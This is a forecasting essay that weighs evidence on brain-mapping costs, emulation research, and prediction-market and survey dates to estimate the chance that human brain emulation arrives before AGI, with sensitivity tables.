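Most of the cost of mapping a brain is human labour. Software traces each neuron through millions of images, and people then correct its mistakes, which can take 40 hours or more for one mouse neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that these corrections would add $7 billion to $21 billion to the cost of mapping a mouse brain. Google has since released PATHFINDER, an AI tool that cuts the human work about 80-fold. Schons now estimates that a first mouse map would cost between $100 million and a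 few hundred million dollars.

A human map is much further off. Correcting a rodent map costs about $1,000 per neuron, while making a human map for $1 billion would require a total cost of about one cent per neuron. If costs fell 12% a year, they would take 88 years to fall that far. The wait drops to 54 years if PATHFINDER's saving applies in full, and to 28 if the budget is also raised to $30 billion. This extrapolation is rough because it goes from rodent costs to a human target, but it shows how much the budget can move the date.

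Brain simulations have improved too. In 2024, researchers at Berkeley published a model of the fruit fly brain based on its complete wiring map. When they sent sugar signals to the model's taste neurons, the resulting activity resembled activity in real flies. The model reproduced a single act of feeding, but it doesn't reproduce flying, singing or learning.

In the same year, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. They guessed the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation ran at 1/120 of the brain's speed.

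The roadmap was only a little early in expecting enough computing power for a human-sized network of simple neurons by 2019. Computing no longer looks like the main obstacle. By one 2026 estimate, a fairly detailed human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips to run at normal speed, and the world already has millions of them.

Critics often point out that nobody has built a convincing digital version of the worm C. elegans, even though it has only about 300 neurons and researchers have had its wiring map since 1986. Schons replies that the worm's neurons are unusually hard to record because it twists as it crawls. That is a fair explanation, but it also means that forty years with a complete map haven't made up for missing data on how the neurons behave.

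### Scanning a human brain

Scanning a human brain would be a major industrial project even if every step worked, because the brain is so large. A mouse brain would take twenty electron microscopes about four years, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so a 2026 estimate puts the work at about 190,000 microscope-years and the cost at around $100 billion.

Expansion microscopy might be cheaper. Technicians use a gel to swell the tissue to about twenty times its original width, so that ordinary light microscopes can show the connections. The best current version is slower, at about 900,000 microscope-years for a human brain. A newer type of microscope collects data 56 times as fast, which would reduce this to 16,000 microscope-years, at a cost of perhaps $4 billion. But the 16,000 figure depends on combining this microscope with tissue preparation fine enough to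 trace neurons, which nobody has done yet.

Finishing in one year would then require 16,000 microscopes, and manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable ones a year. Imaging would take more work if an emulation depends on, say, twenty proteins, because each pass can identify four to six and technicians would have to stain and image the tissue several times. They would also have to know in advance which proteins matter, because the process destroys the brain.

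### How synapses change

A wiring map shows the connections as they were when the brain died. To converse and learn for a month, an emulation also has to change those connections as the living brain would have. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds, but they don't know the full rules by which synapses, the junctions between neurons, strengthen or weaken over hours and days.

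The main difficulty is that nobody can watch this happen in enough detail. Microscopes that show every synapse need dead tissue, so researchers can't use them to see how a synapse changes from one day to the next. They can repeatedly measure neurons in a dish, but those neurons may not behave as they would in a brain.

Small molecular differences also seem to matter. Lack of sleep, common drugs and a change to one amino acid in a protein can all affect how people learn or think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might closely resemble the original at first and then drift away from it, as a person can change during years on a strong medicine.

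Researchers could try to find the rules by growing neurons, stimulating them in known ways and examining them afterwards. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements it would take, so this step could be a small part of the total cost or more expensive than the scan.

Most current models keep their connections fixed, which avoids the problem. This is reasonable for studying how a fly feeds, but progress with such models is weak evidence about when an emulation will meet a criterion that includes learning.

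### Dates for emulation

Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these numbers optimistic. They depend on successfully emulating a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's, which he expects in three to eight years. He says the first human emulation could easily arrive 20 to 50 years later than estimated and cost ten times as much.

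His date also depends on funding that nobody has promised. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Global spending on basic neuroscience was about $8 billion over the past ten years, according to Schons, and emulation itself probably gets a few tens of millions of dollars a year. A $30 billion project would take a thousand years to fund at $30 million a year.

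*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulated 100,000 possible futures. Each one used randomly drawn values for the level of detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, the future cost of computing, and the years that scanning and neuroscience would take. Emulation arrived once the necessary computing, scanning and neuroscience were all in place. The median date was 2064, the middle half of the dates ran from 2053 to 2080, and only 2.4% fell before 2040.

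These figures leave out the runs in which emulation never arrives. In 20% of Sandberg's runs, computers never became good enough. When he used older data on computing costs, that share rose to 51%, yet the median moved earlier, to 2059, probably because many of the slow runs now never reached emulation and so dropped out of the median. Counting every run, the main version gives a 40% chance of emulation by 2064, while the version with older data gives only about 25% by 2059.

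Computing was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of Sandberg's runs, but that part of the model is now outdated. AI companies now spend far more than $1 billion on computers. Hanson had also objected early on to Sandberg's assumption that computing costs would soon stop falling. With fewer limits on computing, the date depends mostly on neuroscience, which Sandberg considered the hardest part to estimate. He described the inputs as his own guesses and told readers to treat the results with great caution.

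Forecasters on Metaculus expect a longer wait. In October 2025, their median forecast for *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. The quartiles were January 2042 and the year 2207, a range so wide that the median is of little use by itself.

### Dates for AGI

In October 2025 the median forecast for Anthony's question was June 2033, with quartiles of October 2028 and June 2045. By late July 2026 the median had moved to October 2032, about six years away. Metaculus also asks about the first "weakly general" AI system, which must pass easier tests. In June 2026 the median for that question was June 2028, so a forecaster who used it would date AGI about four years earlier.

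The surveys discussed earlier give later dates. The median forecast in AI Impacts' newest survey is 2042 for machines that can do every task, and the median from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is 2050 for AGI, if it arrives this century. Plausible medians therefore range from about 6 to 24 years from now, partly because the definitions differ.

### Whether emulation requires knowledge that would give AGI first

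Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues that AGI would probably arrive before brain emulation even if AI research stalled and AGI turned out to need ideas from the brain. Those conditions would seem to give emulation a good chance of coming first.

He points out that a wiring map leaves out details such as chemical signals between neurons, changes in gene activity and the brain's support cells. He thinks measuring and simulating everything is hopeless, so researchers have to find out which details matter, and for that they need to understand what the brain is computing. But anyone who understands how the brain learns can write a program that learns in the same way. That program doesn't need a brain scan or anyone's memories, so someone would probably finish it before the emulation was done.

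AISafety.info compares the development of brain emulation and AGI to the invention of flight. Someone in 1900 who understood birds well enough to build a mechanical one could have used the same knowledge to build a fixed-wing aeroplane, which is much simpler.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that researchers who can copy a brain must also understand it. A technician who knows how each component behaves can copy a circuit board without knowing what the board is for. Similarly, researchers might learn how each type of neuron behaves, combine that with a full wiring map, and run a brain they don't understand. Very fast mapping would help emulation, because the map could then be ready before anyone knew how to build a brain-like AGI. Byrnes accepts that this would make the race close, but he still expects AGI to arrive first, because emulation might need extra data after the shared discovery,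 or a way to translate a person's memories into a form that suits computer chips.

Another reply is that emulation may need neither the map nor the understanding. Researchers could record a person's brain activity and behaviour, train a neural network to predict what comes next, and let the network run on its own predictions. But the network could learn only from what happened during the recordings, so it would miss any memory that never came up. Current recordings in people also miss nearly all neurons. The result would be a simulation rather than an emulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition. If it worked well enough to do a person's intellectual work, it would count as AGI, so this reply is a better argument for AGI arriving first than for emulation doing so.

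Partial successes in brain emulation may also help AGI more than they help emulation. Researchers will probably have working models of some parts of the brain long before they can model all of it, and AI developers could use those models immediately. An emulation team could fill the gaps with machine learning, but each part it invents instead of copying from the brain makes the result less like an emulation and more like ordinary AI.

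Byrnes's argument is persuasive, but nobody has tested it, and the worm shows only that a map of a brain isn't enough to emulate it. The argument matters most if AGI takes a long time to build. If companies build it within a few years by extending today's methods, AGI will come first whether or not he is right.

### Help from AI, and large budgets

AI already speeds up brain mapping, as PATHFINDER shows, and better AI should bring emulation closer. But Schons doubts that AI will speed up every step equally, because faster computers can't shorten the time it takes to stain and scan tissue.

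This help doesn't necessarily make emulation more likely to come first. If emulation arrives early mainly in futures where AI advances quickly, AGI will usually be early in those futures too. The help raises the correlation between the two arrival dates, which lowers the chance that the technology expected later will come first.

An emulation that needs AGI's help can't come before AGI. Even if very advanced AI did all the thinking, people or robots would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice and scan a brain. A 2026 estimate puts the minimum at about six months after AGI, with more than a year being more likely. Forecasters on a Metaculus question by will_aldred (2024) expected it to take much longer. In November 2025, they gave a 1% chance that human mind uploading would happen within five years after AGI.

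A forecaster comparing the two therefore needs the date when emulation would arrive if AGI didn't come first. Most published dates aren't conditional on this, but Manifold's market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* is. Traders gave it a 38% chance, which corresponds to a median of about 2062 with a lognormal spread of 1, close to Sandberg's median. But the market had only a handful of traders, and whatever prevents AGI until 2053 might also hold back neuroscience.

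Funding could change the order more directly. Emulation research now gets far less than a billion dollars a year, while companies spend hundreds of billions on AI. Similar spending on emulation could pay for thousands of microscopes and many parallel attempts at the synapse problem. It would have to start soon, though, because growing neurons and testing on animals take time, and AGI may be only six years away.

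### Combining the evidence without counting it twice

Much of the evidence on emulation comes from the same people. Schons led the work on the 2025 report, then drew on it for his guide and his essay. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, also said human emulation was a few decades away and fly and zebrafish emulations were possible in three to eight years. But one of its scientists co-wrote the report, and Schons had already given the same three-to-eight-year range. These four publications should therefore count as roughly one estimate. Sandberg's model is a second. Metaculus forecasters may well have read both, so their forecast may not be independent.

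Adjusting an estimate can also count the same evidence twice. Schons wrote his estimate with PATHFINDER in mind, so the tool isn't a reason to move his date earlier. Forecasters on Metaculus could already see METR's time horizons rising, so that rise isn't a reason to move their AGI date earlier either. It is safer to take each input from one source, then substitute values from the other sources to see how much the answer changes.

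Suppose emulation is 38 years away, which matches Sandberg's median, and AGI is either 6 or 24 years away. Suppose also that each date has a lognormal spread of 1, and that the two dates have a correlation of 0.3 because wars, the price of computing and other shared causes affect both. The earlier formula then gives emulation a 6% chance of coming first if AGI is 6 years away, and a 35% chance if AGI is 24 years away.

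The next table adds a 16-year wait for AGI, from the AI Impacts survey, and two more waits for emulation. These are 22 years, based on Schons's date, and 47 years, based on Metaculus's. Each cell gives the chance that emulation comes first.

| Median wait for AGI | Emulation in 22 years | Emulation in 38 years | Emulation in 47 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 14% | 6% | 4% |
| 16 years | 39% | 23% | 18% |
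| 24 years | 53% | 35% | 29% |

Emulation is more likely to come first in only one cell, which combines the earliest date for emulation with the latest date for AGI. Even that cell overstates emulation's chances, because Schons's date is for a generic emulation and he presents it as optimistic.

To see which input matters most, start from 6 years for AGI and 38 for emulation and change one input at a time:

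| Input | Range | Chance that emulation comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for AGI | 6 to 24 years | 6% to 35% |
| Median wait for emulation | 47 to 22 years | 4% to 14% |
| Spreads | 1 for both, to 1.4 for AGI and 1.8 for emulation | 6% to 17% |
| Correlation | 0.6 to 0 | 2% to 10% |
| Chance that AGI never arrives | 0% to 10% | 6% to 15% |

Whether emulation comes first depends most on when AGI arrives, so anyone estimating the odds should spend much of their effort on AI. The wider spreads in the table match the quartiles of the Metaculus forecasts. They raise the odds for emulation because it would come first only if something unlikely happened. A small chance that AGI never arrives matters for the same reason.

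Funding for emulation matters much more if AGI is distant. Suppose a huge programme halved the median wait for emulation to 19 years. Emulation's chance of arriving before AGI would rise from 6% to about 17% if AGI is 6 years away, and from 35% to 58% if AGI is 24 years away.

None of these figures includes Byrnes's argument. If he is right, someone would use the same knowledge to build AGI slightly sooner in the futures where emulation would otherwise have come first. A forecaster who is 70% confident in the argument should cut emulation's chance by 70%, from 6% to about 2%, or from 35% to about 10%. Raising the correlation for the same reason would count the argument twice.

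A forecaster who gives equal weight to the two AGI dates would start with an average 20% chance that emulation comes first. The discount for Byrnes's argument lowers that to 6%, and allowing for Sandberg's 20% chance that computers never become good enough lowers it to 5%. These weights are judgements, but they would have to be quite different to make emulation more likely to come first. Hanson's position is consistent because he expects AGI to take a long time, perhaps over a century. If AGI's median wait is 100 years and emulation's is 38, emulation has a 79% chance of coming first. With 70% confidence in Byrnes's argument, even that chance drops to 24%.

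Metaculus has also asked about the order directly. In *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital* (2016), 434 forecasters gave emulation a 1% chance as of October 2025. An earlier version of the page, *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, counts emulation as first only if a functioning, lasting and sane emulated human arrives before any other digital system that can match people in most or all core mental abilities. A separate question on whether mind uploading will happen before AGI also stood at 1%, with 88 forecasters, but the two groups may overlap.

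The 1% forecast is much lower than the site's own dates imply. With the medians and quartiles from October 2025 and a correlation of 0.3, emulation would have a 17% chance of coming first. The question doesn't count futures in which neither technology arrives by 2060, but excluding them only lowers the chance to about 16%. To get to 1%, forecasters would need to believe the correlation is about 0.91, or be about 94% sure of something like Byrnes's argument.

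They may also have included AGI's help in their emulation dates. A quarter of their probability for emulation falls before 2042, and they think AGI will probably exist by then. If most of those early emulations depend on AGI, they can't come before it, and the 17% is too high. The direct forecast is probably the better guide to their view of the order. But it already reflects whatever they think of Byrnes's argument, so lowering the 1% because of that argument would count it twice.

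### What would change the estimate

Because the AGI date has the largest effect, news about AI will usually matter more than news about brains. These observations would justify a noticeable change:

- AI progress slows for several years, or governments agree on a halt to AGI research and enforce it. A halt that moved AGI's median wait from 6 years to 26 would raise emulation's chance from 6% to 37%, or to 11% with 70% confidence in Byrnes's argument.
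- Someone emulates a whole fly or zebrafish brain by about 2034, and the emulation learns as the animal does. This would support Schons's schedule. If nobody has done it by then, his human date is too early.
- The team that emulates the fly can't explain how it learns. That would be good evidence against Byrnes, because it would show that people can copy a brain without understanding it. If AI developers take a learning rule from brain research and build a better AI with it before any emulation works, that would be evidence for him.
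- Researchers predict how neurons fire from dead tissue alone, and the predictions match recordings made while the same animal was alive. Large brains could then do without recordings that may never be possible.
- A laboratory maps a complete mouse brain for around $100 million. The US National Institutes of Health has a project that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.
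- A government or company commits more than $10 billion to human emulation while AGI still looks at least ten years away.
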